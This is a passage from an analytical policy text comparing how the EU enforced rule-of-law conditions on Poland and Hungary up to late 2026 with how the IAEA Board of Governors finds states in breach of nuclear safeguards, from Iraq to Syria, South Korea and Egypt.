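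The ruling did not change the law by itself or impose a fine. In November 2026 the Commission was still withholding €2.2 billion from Hungary over LGBTI rights and academic freedom, according to Mediafax's *Ungaria, aproape de deblocarea a 10 miliarde de euro din fondurile UE*.

### Poland's challenge to the Court's authority

Every EU member accepts the Court's jurisdiction when it joins and cannot opt out while it remains a member. Few international courts have this advantage. Fewer than half of the UN's members accept the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and those that do can withdraw their acceptance.

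On 7 October 2021 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal challenged the basis of this system by rejecting the primacy of EU law, the principle that national courts must apply EU law when it conflicts with national law. The Tribunal held that parts of Articles 1 and 19 of the Treaty on European Union, as the EU court interpreted them, were incompatible with Poland's constitution. The prime minister, Mateusz Morawiecki, had asked for the ruling after the EU court allowed Polish judges to question how the new judicial council chose their colleagues.

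Poland's argument is a serious one, because the EU has only the powers that its members give it, and they never gave it a general power to organise national courts. If the EU court alone decides the limits of the EU's powers, it could extend them without the members' consent. Germany's constitutional court made a similar point in May 2020, when it refused to follow an EU judgment on the European Central Bank's bond purchases. The Commission opened a case against Germany but closed it in December 2021, after the German government gave assurances that it respected the primacy of EU law.

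The EU court required courts that may apply EU law to be independent, because otherwise people could not rely on EU rights against their own government. It did not claim a general power over Polish courts. The German judges had objected to one decision on one programme, whereas the Polish Tribunal objected to the treaty provision that protects judicial independence. It did so at the request of a government accused of undermining that independence. In 2005 the Tribunal had held that, if the constitution and EU law conflicted irreconcilably, Poland could amend its constitution, seek a change in EU law or leave the Union. In 2021 the government did none of these things and remained a member while rejecting part of what membership required.

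The Commission sued Poland over the Tribunal's rulings. In December 2025 the Court of Justice held that the rulings had broken EU law, and that the Tribunal was not an independent court because of how its president and some of its judges had been appointed (C-448/23). The Tribunal had already denied the Court's authority, so another judgment was unlikely to change its position.

Polish rulings of this kind could not stop the EU from collecting its fines. Poland cited the Tribunal's case law to challenge the deductions over the disciplinary chamber, but the General Court held that this case law could not cancel the debt. The Commission was deducting the fines from money it already held, so it did not need a Polish official or judge to cooperate. Deduction works as long as a state is due to receive more from the EU than it owes in fines. Even a member that pays in more than it gets back usually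 receives some farm subsidies through its government, from which the Commission could deduct a fine.

Orders to restore judicial independence work only if people inside the country act on them. Gersdorf and her colleagues could return to the Supreme Court in 2018 because they were willing to rely on the EU court's order before parliament changed the law. Other judges were punished for following EU rulings. In 2019, after the EU court had told Polish judges to check the new judicial council's independence, Paweł Juszczyszyn, a judge in Olsztyn, tried to examine how the council's members had won their nominations. The disciplinary chamber suspended him in February 2020, and he did not return to work until May 2022.

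## Lifting sanctions: Poland after 2023 and Hungary after 2026

Neither fines nor frozen money made PiS or Fidesz give up its influence over the courts. After voters removed PiS in October 2023 and Fidesz in April 2026, the EU had to decide when the new governments had done enough for it to release the money and close the Article 7 cases.

A member has restored compliance when the institutions it needed to join are doing their job again, under laws that protect them. A new government can offer a promise, a changed law or a changed practice as grounds for lifting a sanction. In the earlier example of the nuclear regulator that lost its budget, the promise would be a plan to restore the funding, the changed law would be a budget that restores it, and the changed practice would be inspectors visiting plants again. A government can write a plan in weeks and pass a law in months, but practice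 takes longer to judge because, for example, nobody can tell whether a prosecutor is independent until a case against someone powerful comes up.

Under Advocate General Ćapeta's opinion on the €10.2 billion released to Hungary in 2023, the Commission would have to wait until practice had changed before releasing funds. She also criticised the Commission for not dealing adequately with other new laws that could offset the reforms, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union. Unless the Commission examines such laws, a government could strengthen a judicial council in one statute and weaken it in a later one.

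### Poland: money released on a plan

PiS came first in the election of 15 October 2023 with 35% of the vote, but three opposition groups won 248 of the 460 seats in the lower house, and Donald Tusk formed a government in December. In February 2024 his justice minister showed the other EU governments an action plan for restoring independent courts. By the end of that month the Commission had made it possible for Poland to receive up to €137 billion in recovery and cohesion money. In May it closed the Article 7 case because it no longer saw a clear risk of a serious breach.

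Both decisions rested on the plan and on remedies that PiS had adopted before it lost office. Maurice (2026), in *Hungary after Orbán*, a policy brief published four days before Hungary's election, argues that the decisions came too early. Most of the planned reforms needed the signature of President Andrzej Duda, who came from PiS. In 2024 he sent bills on the judicial council and the Constitutional Tribunal to the Tribunal for review. Tusk's coalition would have needed 276 votes to override a veto, 28 more than it had won. Karol Nawrocki, whom PiS also supported, succeeded Duda in August 2025 and continued to block the reforms.

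In April 2026, according to Maurice, the politically chosen judicial council still oversaw the appointment of judges. About a third of Poland's serving judges, and 60% of those on the Supreme Court, had obtained their posts under it. The Tribunal and one of the Supreme Court's chambers also remained unreformed, although the EU court had ruled in 2025 that neither was independent. Delaying the reforms adds to the damage, because any later law will have to settle the status of more judges and judgments.

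Holding back the €137 billion would probably not have restored the independence of Poland's courts. Maurice thinks that releasing all the money at once deprived the EU and Polish civil society of a way to press the people blocking reform, but those people were Tusk's opponents. A president allied with PiS had little reason to help Tusk get the money, and might have gained from his failure to get it. Duda had not always yielded to financial pressure even when his own party needed the money. In February 2023, with PiS in government and the recovery fund still closed to Poland, instead of signing a law that the Commission wanted, he referred it to the Tribunal.

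Maurice's argument about monitoring is stronger. The Commission released the money without any system for checking whether Poland carried out the plan, or for responding if it did not. The Commission could reopen Article 7 or withhold money again, but that would be awkward while Tusk is in office, because his government wants the reforms.

### Hungary: a majority that could change the constitution

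Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 141 of the 199 seats in Hungary's parliament on 12 April 2026, and Fidesz and its ally won 52. Turnout was 79%, the highest since the country's first free election in 1990 (Wahl 2026, *Hungary*). Tisza had more than the 133 seats needed for a two-thirds majority, so it could rewrite the constitution and the cardinal laws in which Fidesz had entrenched its changes, an option Tusk never had in Poland.

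In July parliament passed a constitutional amendment that ended the term of President Tamás Sulyok, a Fidesz appointee. It then elected a former judge of the European Court of Human Rights to replace him, in a vote that Fidesz boycotted. The amendment also cut the number of laws that need a two-thirds majority and restored the Constitutional Court's full jurisdiction and its right to choose its own president. By November the government had changed more than a hundred laws, according to tportal's *Mađarska mijenja zakone i vraća europski novac*. It had stopped ruling by emergency decree and abolished the Sovereignty Protection Office, which Orbán had created to investigate groups with foreign funding.

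Hungary also joined the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which Orbán had refused to do. The office can pursue fraud committed against the EU budget since June 2021, so it can examine the last five years of Fidesz's rule. It expects to start work in Hungary in 2027, after a Hungarian prosecutor is appointed.

Some of Tisza's methods resemble those of Fidesz. The July amendment set an age limit of 70 for Constitutional Court judges, which ended the terms of four of them on 1 September, including the court's president, Péter Polt. Fidesz had removed more than 200 ordinary judges in a similar way in 2012. The new limit removed far fewer judges and brings back an older rule. It also came with wider powers for the court, which make it easier for the judges to stop Tisza. But Tisza can choose the four successors without the opposition's agreement. Another provision limits members of parliament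 to three terms, which affects Fidesz's veterans far more than Tisza's newcomers. Kinga Gál, a Fidesz member of the European Parliament, called it a retroactive restriction on the opposition, according to Origo's *Brüsszel megdicsérte a Tisza-kormányt az LMBTQ-jogok kiterjesztése miatt* (2026).

Poland's experience suggests that Tisza could hardly have restored independent courts while leaving every Fidesz appointee in place. Wahl cites a warning from legal adviser Gábor Spuller that the Commission should check whether Hungary is rebuilding independent institutions, not only whether violations have stopped. The evidence of independence will come when the new judges have to decide a case that matters to Tisza.

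### The €16.4 billion agreement

On 29 May, less than three weeks after taking office, Magyar agreed with Commission President Ursula von der Leyen on how Hungary could obtain €16.4 billion. The breakdown in Radio Moldova's *EU unblocks €16.4bn for Hungary as rule of law improves* shows that this total includes the €4.2 billion the Council freed in October.

| Part of the May total | Amount | Main conditions | Latest step |
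| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recovery fund | €10 billion (€6.5 billion in grants, €3.5 billion in loans) | 27 rule-of-law milestones and over 100 other targets, by 31 August | Hungary reported at the end of August that it had met them all. Commission assessment due by 20 November |
| Cohesion money suspended under the conditionality regulation | €4.2 billion | Remedies for corruption, conflicts of interest and weak procurement rules | Council ended the suspension on 13 October |
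| Other cohesion money | €2.2 billion | Mainly academic freedom | Still withheld in November |

In April, Maurice thought it highly unlikely that a new government could claim the whole recovery allocation before the deadline. The original plan had 368 milestones and targets, and the Commission had not yet assessed any of them. The May agreement replaced that plan with a shorter one, which EU finance ministers approved on 10 July.

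Hungary notified the Commission on 9 September that it had completed the remedies required to release the €4.2 billion. The Commission agreed two weeks later, as Portfolio's *Megszületett a várva várt döntés* (2026) points out, although the two sides had been discussing the reforms since May. Most of the remedies it accepted were changes already made to the law. Parliament had given the Integrity Authority more powers and better access to data, introduced a wider system of asset declarations, and let courts review more of the decisions made by investigators and prosecutors. One important remedy was incomplete, because the government had put new conflict-of-interest rules on the university foundations but had not finished abolishing the foundations as promised.

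Calea Europeană's *Comisia Europeană propune deblocarea a 4,2 miliarde de euro* (2026) reports that the Commission also said it had assessed how Hungary was applying the measures. But many of them were only months old, and the Commission's July report had found few prosecutions and final judgments in high-level corruption cases. Investigators have since been more active. N1's *Prvih šest mjeseci Magyarove vlasti* reports that in November the new asset-recovery office announced it had seized about €18 million in cash in a case involving a former Fidesz minister, who denies wrongdoing. This is a change in practice, though it is easier for a government to see its predecessors prosecuted than its own members.

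On 24 November Michael McGrath, the justice commissioner, told Parliament that Hungary still lacked rules on lobbying and transparent party finance. He said the lower courts needed a clearer way of allocating cases to judges, and people under secret surveillance needed better legal protection. The government also had to distribute state advertising fairly, improve access to public information and remove obstacles to the work of independent organisations, according to Portfolio's *Komoly dicséretet kapott a magyar kormány az Európai Bizottságtól* (2026). McGrath did offer some evidence about practice, saying that the Commission had received no reports of undue pressure on judges since May.

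### Closing the Article 7 case against Hungary

The Commission could close Poland's case because it had opened it. Parliament opened the case against Hungary, and the treaties do not explain how to end it. Withdrawing it would take two thirds of Parliament, or at least 480 of its 719 members, according to Genovese (2026), in *MEPs on track to end article 7 'nuclear option' against Hungary*.

In April, before Magyar had taken office, Manfred Weber called for first steps towards closing the EU's procedure against Hungary, citing Magyar's commitments to the rule of law (cash.ch's *Weber will Ende von EU-Strafverfahren gegen Ungarn einleiten*). Weber leads the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), Magyar's political family. Csaba Dömötör of Fidesz replied that the new Hungarian parliament had not yet met, let alone changed a law, and that this proved the procedure had never been about the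 rule of law (Világgazdaság's *Kiakadt a Fidesz politikusa Magyar Péter brüsszeli pártjának döntése után* (2026)). His conclusion goes too far, because the European Parliament's complaints of 2018 could be sound even if Weber wanted to drop them for a political ally. But Fidesz would not have had this argument if Weber had waited for the reforms.

The money came with lists of conditions, but nobody had set any for closing Article 7, as Népszava's *Magyar Péter az Európai Parlament elnökével tárgyalt* noted in June. Tineke Strik, the Green member who leads Parliament's work on the case, told Genovese in September that she would use a checklist that included repealing the law restricting minors' access to LGBTI content. In October, Hungary repealed the provisions that broke EU law. After visiting Budapest that month, Strik praised the quick progress but said Parliament's concerns went well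 beyond those attached to the funds, according to Centrum.cz's *Magyar mění Maďarsko rychlostí, která překvapila i europoslance*.

In early November the EPP's group in Parliament called for the case to end and for monitoring of the reforms to continue instead (infoGyőr's *Az Európai Néppárt a Magyarországgal szembeni, 7. cikk szerinti eljárás lezárását szorgalmazza* (2026)). It repeated the call on the day of McGrath's speech, this time claiming that Hungary no longer breaches the EU's core values (EPP Group's *End Article 7 proceedings against Hungary*). That claim is hard to reconcile with the daily fine Hungary was still incurring over its asylum rules, because migrants' rights were part of Parliament's original complaint.

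In the debate on 24 November, the social democrats, Greens and the Left thought it too early to close the case. Tportal also counted the liberals among the doubters, but ABC Color's *La Eurocámara tantea el cierre del expediente a Hungría* (2026) quotes the liberal Sophie Wilmès as wanting Parliament to reconsider the case and send an encouraging message, though not a "blank cheque". The EPP has 184 members and the groups to its right have almost 200, so closing the case would take nearly 100 votes from other groups. The groups to the right include Fidesz, which has always opposed the procedure, so Magyar may depend on the votes of members who accuse him of destroying democracy. Parliament expected to vote in December, but Strik had said in September that her report would not be ready until early 2027.

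### Did outside pressure bring the two countries back?

Klára Dobrev, a Hungarian social democrat, argued in the November debate that Orbán's system collapsed soon after the EU stopped financing it in 2022. If frozen money brought down either the Polish or the Hungarian government, voters must have felt the loss and blamed their own government, and enough of them must have voted differently as a result.

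Hungarians probably felt some of the cost, but inflation affected households more directly. It peaked at over 25% in Hungary in January 2023, a month after the Council's decision, and at over 18% in Poland in February. The freeze on investment money cannot have caused the Hungarian peak, because it had hardly had time to affect anything.

The evidence on whether voters blamed the government is mostly indirect. Tusk and Magyar both promised to unlock the money, so both must have thought that voters would hold the government responsible. But Magyar campaigned mainly on corruption, which is difficult to separate from the frozen funds. The EU suspended the money because of corruption, and a voter who was angry about one had probably heard about the other. In Poland, research by Stiansen and colleagues found no significant effect on support for PiS, which counts against both the hope that voters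 would punish the government and the fear that they would rally to it.

The timing of the two parties' decline does not fit the claim well either. PiS fell sharply in the polls in autumn 2020, after the Constitutional Tribunal banned almost all abortions but before the EU had withheld any money from Poland, and it did not regain its 2019 level. Fidesz still won 45% of the vote in the European election of June 2024, eighteen months after the suspension, and Tisza won 30%. Magyar had entered politics only that February, after a scandal over a presidential pardon in a child abuse case. Opposition unity does not explain both results, since Hungary's opposition lost badly in 2022 when it was united and Poland's won in 2023 with three separate lists.

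The frozen money would also have needed a large effect on the vote to decide either election. In Poland, PiS and the far-right Confederation together fell 19 seats short of a majority in 2023. One percentage point of the vote is worth roughly five seats in the lower house, so the frozen money would have had to reduce their combined vote share by about four points. In Hungary, Fidesz and its ally fell from 135 seats to 52.

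A smaller effect could still have mattered in Hungary, where Tisza won only eight seats more than it needed for a two-thirds majority. More than half of Hungary's seats go to the candidate who comes first in a district, and a small swing can decide several of them. Without the two-thirds majority, Magyar would still have become prime minister, but he would have faced a president from the old regime and a constitution he could not amend, much as Tusk did. Nobody has shown that the frozen money gave Tisza its two-thirds majority, but that is more plausible than the claim that the money decided who governed.

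EU pressure is easier to credit for what happened after the Hungarian election. Magyar wanted many of the reforms anyway, but the recovery fund's deadline gave him a reason to pass them by the end of August, and the Commission's conditions specified which ones to pass first. Maurice adds that outside pressure helped Polish civil society keep resisting while PiS was in power. Both effects are possible even if the EU didn't change any voters' minds.

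### Early or late release

When the EU releases frozen money, it faces the same problem as when it admits a new member, because it can no longer withhold the reward. If it pays early, it helps a friendly government but may lose its leverage before the reforms are secure. If it waits, it may weaken the people trying to carry out those reforms. Voters who elected a government to unlock the funds may conclude that it has failed, and some of the money lapses in the meantime. Hungary stood to lose about another €1 billion in cohesion funds at the end of 2026.

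Maurice proposes releasing the money in stages as a country completes verifiable reforms. The government would first agree with the Commission on a binding plan with deadlines, then start with quick steps that show good faith, such as joining the European Public Prosecutor's Office and obeying EU court rulings. If a hostile president or the lack of a two-thirds majority blocked a reform, the EU would adjust the milestones and pay for what the government could achieve. The Commission would publish its criteria in advance and give reasons for each release.

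Monitoring would continue after the payments and, if necessary, beyond the next election. Maurice models this on the surveillance of euro countries that had received financial rescues. The Commission would report regularly, the Council could recommend corrections, and the EU would suspend funds if the government ignored them. Monitoring would end once the country had repaired its courts, anti-corruption bodies, media and other checks on government.

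The proposal would have suited Poland, where the government could have received money for the reforms it had the power to make while the rest of the plan stayed under review. It is harder to apply to money with a payment deadline. The recovery fund accounts for about three fifths of Hungary's €16.4 billion, and the Commission can pay it only until 31 December 2026, so it cannot hold back a share until 2028 to see whether the new courts are independent.

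The EU gets another chance to enforce its conditions with each new budget, unlike with accession. If Hungary or Poland relapsed, the Commission could propose withholding money from the 2028–2034 budget, although a qualified majority of governments would have to agree. The Commission might not recommend this against a government it likes, which is the weak point in Maurice's scheme. Von der Leyen, Tusk and Magyar all belong to the EPP's political family, and Maurice notes that the EPP protected Orbán too until his party left it in 2021.

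## How the IAEA finds a state in breach: Iraq to Syria

When a state breaks its safeguards agreement, the IAEA's strongest response is a noncompliance finding, a formal decision that the breach occurred. It then refers the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The IAEA itself cannot fine a state or freeze its share of a common budget. Hungary and Poland changed their courts through published laws, so the EU always knew what they had done. The IAEA usually has to discover a breach before it can respond, and it has seldom done so alone.

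### From the inspectors to the Security Council

Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute sets out the procedure. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (Goldschmidt, 2009), by a former head of the agency's safeguards department, divides it into five steps. Inspectors report any noncompliance to the director general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. The Board decides whether noncompliance occurred. If it finds a breach, it must call on the state to remedy it "forthwith" and must report it to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly.

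If the state does not correct the breach within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off assistance from the agency or its members and ask for the return of materials and equipment. The General Conference, where all members sit, can also suspend a persistent violator's membership rights by a two-thirds vote on the Board's recommendation. These penalties matter little to a government willing to risk a great deal for a weapon. When the Board suspended most technical aid to North Korea in June 1994, North Korea left the agency within days.

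The Board needs only a simple majority of the members that vote yes or no, so abstentions have no effect and no state has a veto. Unlike under Article 7 of the EU treaty, a single ally therefore cannot block a finding against an accused government. At the next stage, any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto sanctions.

Inspectors are unlikely ever to find a finished bomb, so paragraph 19 of the standard safeguards agreement that NPT parties sign lets the Board report a state if the IAEA "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material to weapons. The Board must first consider how much assurance the inspections have provided and give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. Under paragraph 18, the Board can also demand any step that is essential and urgent for verification. If a finding required proof of where material went, a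 state could avoid one by locking the inspectors out. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, concludes that refusing to cooperate is enough for a finding, even without such proof.

### A finding without a definition

The Statute, the NPT and the standard agreement all leave noncompliance undefined. According to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*, the agreement does not use the word, and the IAEA's members have never tried to agree on a meaning. Carlson reserves the term for a material breach, one that defeats the purpose of the agreement and is serious enough for the Security Council. Goldschmidt uses a lower threshold, under which a failure to declare nuclear material or activities is noncompliance if it went on for a long time or the state deliberately concealed it. The two approaches give different answers for South Korea and Egypt. Carlson counts six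 cases up to 2022, while Arms Control Today counts eight, probably because it includes those two countries.

The Statute makes inspectors responsible for determining whether a state complies, but the Board makes the finding. Iran used this division to argue that the Board had no legal basis for acting against it, because the inspectors had never concluded there was "non-compliance". Goldschmidt replies that the inspectors need not use that word. The director general's 2004 report on Libya said only that the country was "in breach of its obligation to comply", and the Board still made a finding. The inspectors supply the facts, and the Board adds what Carnegie Endowment (2012) describes as a political judgment.

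The texts also differ on whether the Board must report noncompliance to the Security Council. The Statute says that it "shall", but paragraph 19 says that it "may". Arms Control Today reads the agreement as giving the IAEA flexibility over whether to report. Carlson, relying on a record of the negotiations, argues that "may" only allows the Board to report a state on strong suspicion, and that the Board must report once it has made a finding. His reading is more convincing, since the negotiators wanted to preserve the Board's powers under the Statute.

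Even on Carlson's reading, the Board has no deadline for reporting a finding to the Council. The Board found Iran noncompliant in September 2005 and reported it the following February. After a second finding in June 2025, the Board waited fifteen months. During such a gap, the finding works as a warning, because the state knows that the Board has already decided it is in breach and can send the case to the Council at any meeting.

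### The findings since 1991

The Board meets in private and does not officially publish its votes, so the counts usually come from diplomats. Diplomats supplied the counts for Syria in Naharnet's *IAEA Reports Syria to Security Council over Secret Reactor Claims* and for Iran in 2025 in the Reuters report carried by MyJoyOnline. In the table, a dash marks a missing count.

| Finding | How the breach came to light | Time from breach to finding | Votes for, against and abstaining | Referral to the Security Council | What followed |
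| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iraq, July 1991 | Inspections after the Gulf War | Up to a decade | – | 1991 | Inspectors dismantled the programme on the Council's orders |
| Romania, 1992 | A new government reported it | 7 years | – | 1992, for information only | No penalty, since the work had ended with the old regime |
| North Korea, April 1993 | IAEA samples contradicted its declaration | Under a year from that declaration | 28, 2, 4 | April 1993 | The Council urged compliance but imposed no sanctions until 2006 |
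| Libya, March 2004 | Libya disclosed it | Over 20 years | Consensus | March 2004, for information only | Libya gave up the programme, and the US eased sanctions |
| Iran, September 2005 | An opposition group named secret sites in 2002 | About 18 years | 22, 1, 12 | February 2006 | Council sanctions from December 2006 |
| Syria, June 2011 | Israel bombed a reactor in 2007 | Nearly 4 years from the bombing | 17, 6, 11 | June 2011 | No Council action. A new government resolved the case in 2026 |
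| Iran, June 2025 | Documents that Israel took from Tehran, and IAEA samples | About 6 years | 19, 3, 11 | September 2026 | Israel and the US bombed nuclear sites in June 2025 |

bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) puts the vote on the latest referral at 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions. If the Board needed four fifths of its members, as the EU's Council does for a mere risk finding, it would need 28 votes. Of the contested votes in the table, only the one on North Korea reached that number.

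The second column is less encouraging because the IAEA's own inspections uncovered only the breach in North Korea. In the other cases, the first lead came from a war, an air strike, a change of government, a foreign intelligence service or a confession. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, also credits the agency with detecting only the North Korean case among those he compares.

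In the earlier arithmetic model, p was the probability that a violation draws a sanction. For a secret violation, p is the product of three probabilities: that the IAEA learns of the breach, that the Board then makes a finding, and that the Council then acts. With invented values of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25,

p = 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.1.

In that model, the one-year sanction deterred a government only if p was at least 0.3. Perfect detection would raise p here only to 0.2, because the Council would still usually do nothing.

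### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and during the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research centre, at Tuwaitha near Baghdad. They found that the material Iraq had declared matched its records. At the same time, Iraq was secretly learning to enrich uranium for use in a bomb by raising the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995) notes that some of this work took place close to the sites under inspection. But inspectors did not routinely enter buildings that Iraq had not declared.

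In April 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the Security Council ordered the country to give up its weapons programmes and admit inspectors anywhere. In June, inspectors photographed lorries carrying away equipment for enriching uranium while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme in early July, and the Board found it in breach later that month. Until then Iraq had been a party in good standing. In the terms used earlier, it had cheated but not backslid.

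The discovery changed how the IAEA understood its powers. Many had assumed that it could check only the material a state declared, a belief that Arms Control Today's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* calls ill-founded. The standard agreement requires safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use, so the Board concluded that inspectors could also check whether a declaration was complete. The agreement already allowed special inspections at undeclared places, but the agency needed a reason to request one.

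In May 1997 the Board approved a model for a further agreement, the Additional Protocol, to help inspectors find such reasons. A state that accepts the protocol also declares activities that support a nuclear programme without using nuclear material, such as making parts for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take swabs that reveal tiny traces of uranium or plutonium.

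States can refuse the protocol. By 1997 nearly every country had joined the NPT, so the IAEA could not make acceptance an entry condition for them, and a government with something to hide had good reason to decline. Goldschmidt points out that a state that accepts the protocol can also break the rules in new ways, such as by failing to declare a centrifuge workshop. Syria still had no protocol in force in September 2026.

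### Libya's disclosure

Libya joined the NPT in 1975 and worked on an undeclared weapons programme from the early 1980s. It bought centrifuges and a weapon design from the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer. In 2003 its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, began secret talks with Britain and the United States. That October, Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and in December Gaddafi announced that he would give up the programme.

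In March 2004 the Board found Libya noncompliant, commended it for starting to fix the breaches and reported it to the Security Council "for information purposes only". The Council's president welcomed Libya's cooperation the following month. According to Goldschmidt, the United States stopped applying its Iran–Libya sanctions law to Libya in April 2004 and took the country off its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2006. France negotiated a nuclear cooperation agreement, and in January 2008 Libya took a seat on the Security Council. That September the IAEA reported that Libya had given inspectors more access than its agreements required and that it would treat safeguards there as routine.

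Goldschmidt argues that this shows a finding need not lead to punishment. But individual governments gave the rewards in return for disarmament, and the finding came after Libya had decided to disarm. The example became less attractive to other governments in 2011, when NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Gaddafi and North Korea's foreign ministry called Libya's disarmament a trap.

### Syria: fifteen years in breach

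In September 2007 Israel bombed a building in Deir al-Zor, in eastern Syria, that it said was a nearly finished nuclear reactor. Syria denied this and cleared the site. It let inspectors visit once, in 2008, and they found particles of processed uranium. Syria then refused access to other locations, where it removed large containers and levelled the ground after the IAEA asked to see them. Goldschmidt thought that in November 2008 the Board should have given Syria 30 days to open these locations and then sought a special inspection, but the Board did neither.

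The director general reported in May 2011 that the building was "very likely" a reactor, and on 9 June the Board voted on whether to find Syria in breach. Hibbs (2011) reports in *The IAEA and Syria* that supporters said the finding was needed to defend the credibility of safeguards after nearly four years of defiance. Diplomats from states that abstained thought "very likely" was too weak a basis for a referral, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN*. Another objection was that a destroyed site could not threaten international peace.

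Russia and China voted against the finding and could veto any sanctions in the Security Council. Two weeks later, Lieberman (2011), an arms control specialist, called the resolution "an empty victory". She was right about the Council, which received the case on 16 June and took no action. The Board kept Syria on its agenda, but inspectors did not return to the bombed site for eighteen years.

Bashar al-Assad's government began to admit inspectors to related sites in 2024, shortly before rebels overthrew it that December. In June 2025 the new president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, agreed to unrestricted access. Arms Control Today (2025) reports that samples from one of three sites contained man-made uranium particles, some consistent with turning processed ore into uranium oxide.

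A larger discovery followed a year later, when Syria wrote to the IAEA on 17 July 2026 that it had found a store of nuclear material (Davenport, 2026, *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*). In August Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, visited the store and the bombed site, where excavation had already begun. Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026) reports that he also saw a large stock of graphite, which this type of reactor uses to slow neutrons.

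The IAEA confirmed in its report of 1 September that the building was a reactor under construction. It identified the plant that made the fuel and counted about 73 tonnes of uranium metal, including 55 tonnes in fuel rods (Murphy, *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*, 2026). The EU (2026) said the reactor resembled North Korea's at Yongbyon. Grossi said it was almost complete and could have produced material for weapons (Al-Monitor, *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*, 2026).

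So the abstaining states had underestimated the evidence in 2011. The argument that nothing dangerous remained was also partly wrong, because the bombing had left the uranium fuel intact. Syria had no reactor to turn it into plutonium, which limited the danger, but nobody outside the country was checking on it.

Syria has now filed the accounting reports and design information that Assad's government withheld. The uranium will stay in the country under IAEA seals and cameras. On 9 September 2026 the Board resolved by consensus that Syria was no longer noncompliant (Murphy 2026, *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*). The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on the same day. A week later Syria and the IAEA signed a framework for technical cooperation (Alalouni 2026, *Syria, IAEA sign Country Programme Framework*).

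The Board had stronger grounds for lifting its finding than the EU had for releasing Poland's money on the basis of a plan, because inspectors had already visited the sites and counted the fuel. However, the Nordic and Baltic States (2026) noted that some sample results were still pending, and Farrey (2026), in *Syria*, said for Britain that the origin of the material still needed explaining. US intelligence believes that North Korea helped build the reactor. In its resolution, the Board asked Grossi to keep reporting, but Syria is no longer a regular item on its agenda.

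The Nordic and Baltic governments argued that the outcome proved the Board right to keep the case open. The open case did give the new government a list of questions to answer. But in thirteen years the finding had not persuaded Assad's government to cooperate fully. Syria did so only after his fall, just as Romania disclosed its breach after a revolution. Not every reward depended on closing the case, since the EU fully restored its cooperation agreement with Syria in May 2026, four months before the Board's decision.

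### South Korea and Egypt: discretion or unequal treatment?

South Korea accepted the Additional Protocol in 2004. While preparing the country's first declaration that June, officials discovered that scientists at a state research institute had carried out nuclear experiments without reporting them. The scientists had separated a small amount of plutonium in 1982 and enriched uranium with lasers in 2000. The enrichment produced only about 200 milligrams, but some of it came fairly close to weapons grade. The government told the IAEA and said it had not known about the experiments or authorised them.

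Egypt's case began when IAEA staff noticed that scientific publications referred to undeclared work. The director general reported in February 2005 that Egypt had failed to declare 67 kg of uranium tetrafluoride (a compound used in making uranium metal), 3 kg of uranium metal and some imported fuel rods enriched to 10%. Between 1990 and 2003, Egyptian scientists had also irradiated small amounts of uranium and thorium and dissolved them in undeclared laboratories, a technique useful for extracting plutonium.

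The Board made no finding of breach against South Korea or Egypt. In November 2004 its chairman, summing up the discussion of South Korea, called the failure to report a "serious concern" and welcomed the country's cooperation. The Board responded similarly to Egypt but, unlike with South Korea, did not ask for the director general's report to be made public.

Carlson defends this as a proper use of judgment. A failure to declare raises a suspicion of diversion, which the state must then dispel. It can do so by showing that the cause was a misunderstanding, poor training or a weak regulator, and Carlson sees all of these in both countries. The quantities were small, neither case involved the armed forces and both governments cooperated. The negotiators of the standard agreement also wanted to protect states from referral over matters unrelated to diversion. In *Proliferation Alert!*, Findlay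 supports the use of judgment more broadly. He found that none of the IAEA's cases had followed the prescribed procedure, and concluded that skilful diplomacy works better than a rigid formula.

Goldschmidt accepts most of these facts but thinks they should affect only what the Board does after a finding. He calls both cases clear noncompliance and rejects the excuses. Iran had tested centrifuges with only 1.6 kg of uranium gas, and the Board did not consider that trivial. Publishing an experiment cannot replace declaring it, or any state could excuse an undeclared experiment by pointing to an obscure article. Some of Egypt's work was decades old, but some had continued until about the time the investigation began. He also suspects that politics influenced the Board, because South Korea was taking part in the talks on North Korea's nuclear programme and the Board had not yet made a finding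 against Iran, whose breaches were far worse.

Porter, in *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard*, goes further, claiming that South Korean officials pressed the agency's director general to leave the enrichment out of his report. He takes it as obvious that the experiments were meant for weapons. The evidence does not support that, since the IAEA found no sign that the experiments had continued and had concluded by 2007 that all of South Korea's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

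Romania is the best comparison for South Korea. Romanian scientists separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985 under the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, and the government that replaced him reported it. South Korea separated more plutonium and also enriched uranium. Both governments came forward voluntarily, but the Board reported only Romania to the Security Council. The Board had some reason to distinguish them, because Ceaușescu's government had wanted a weapon. But Romania's referral was for information only and did the country no apparent harm, so the Board could have treated South Korea the same way.

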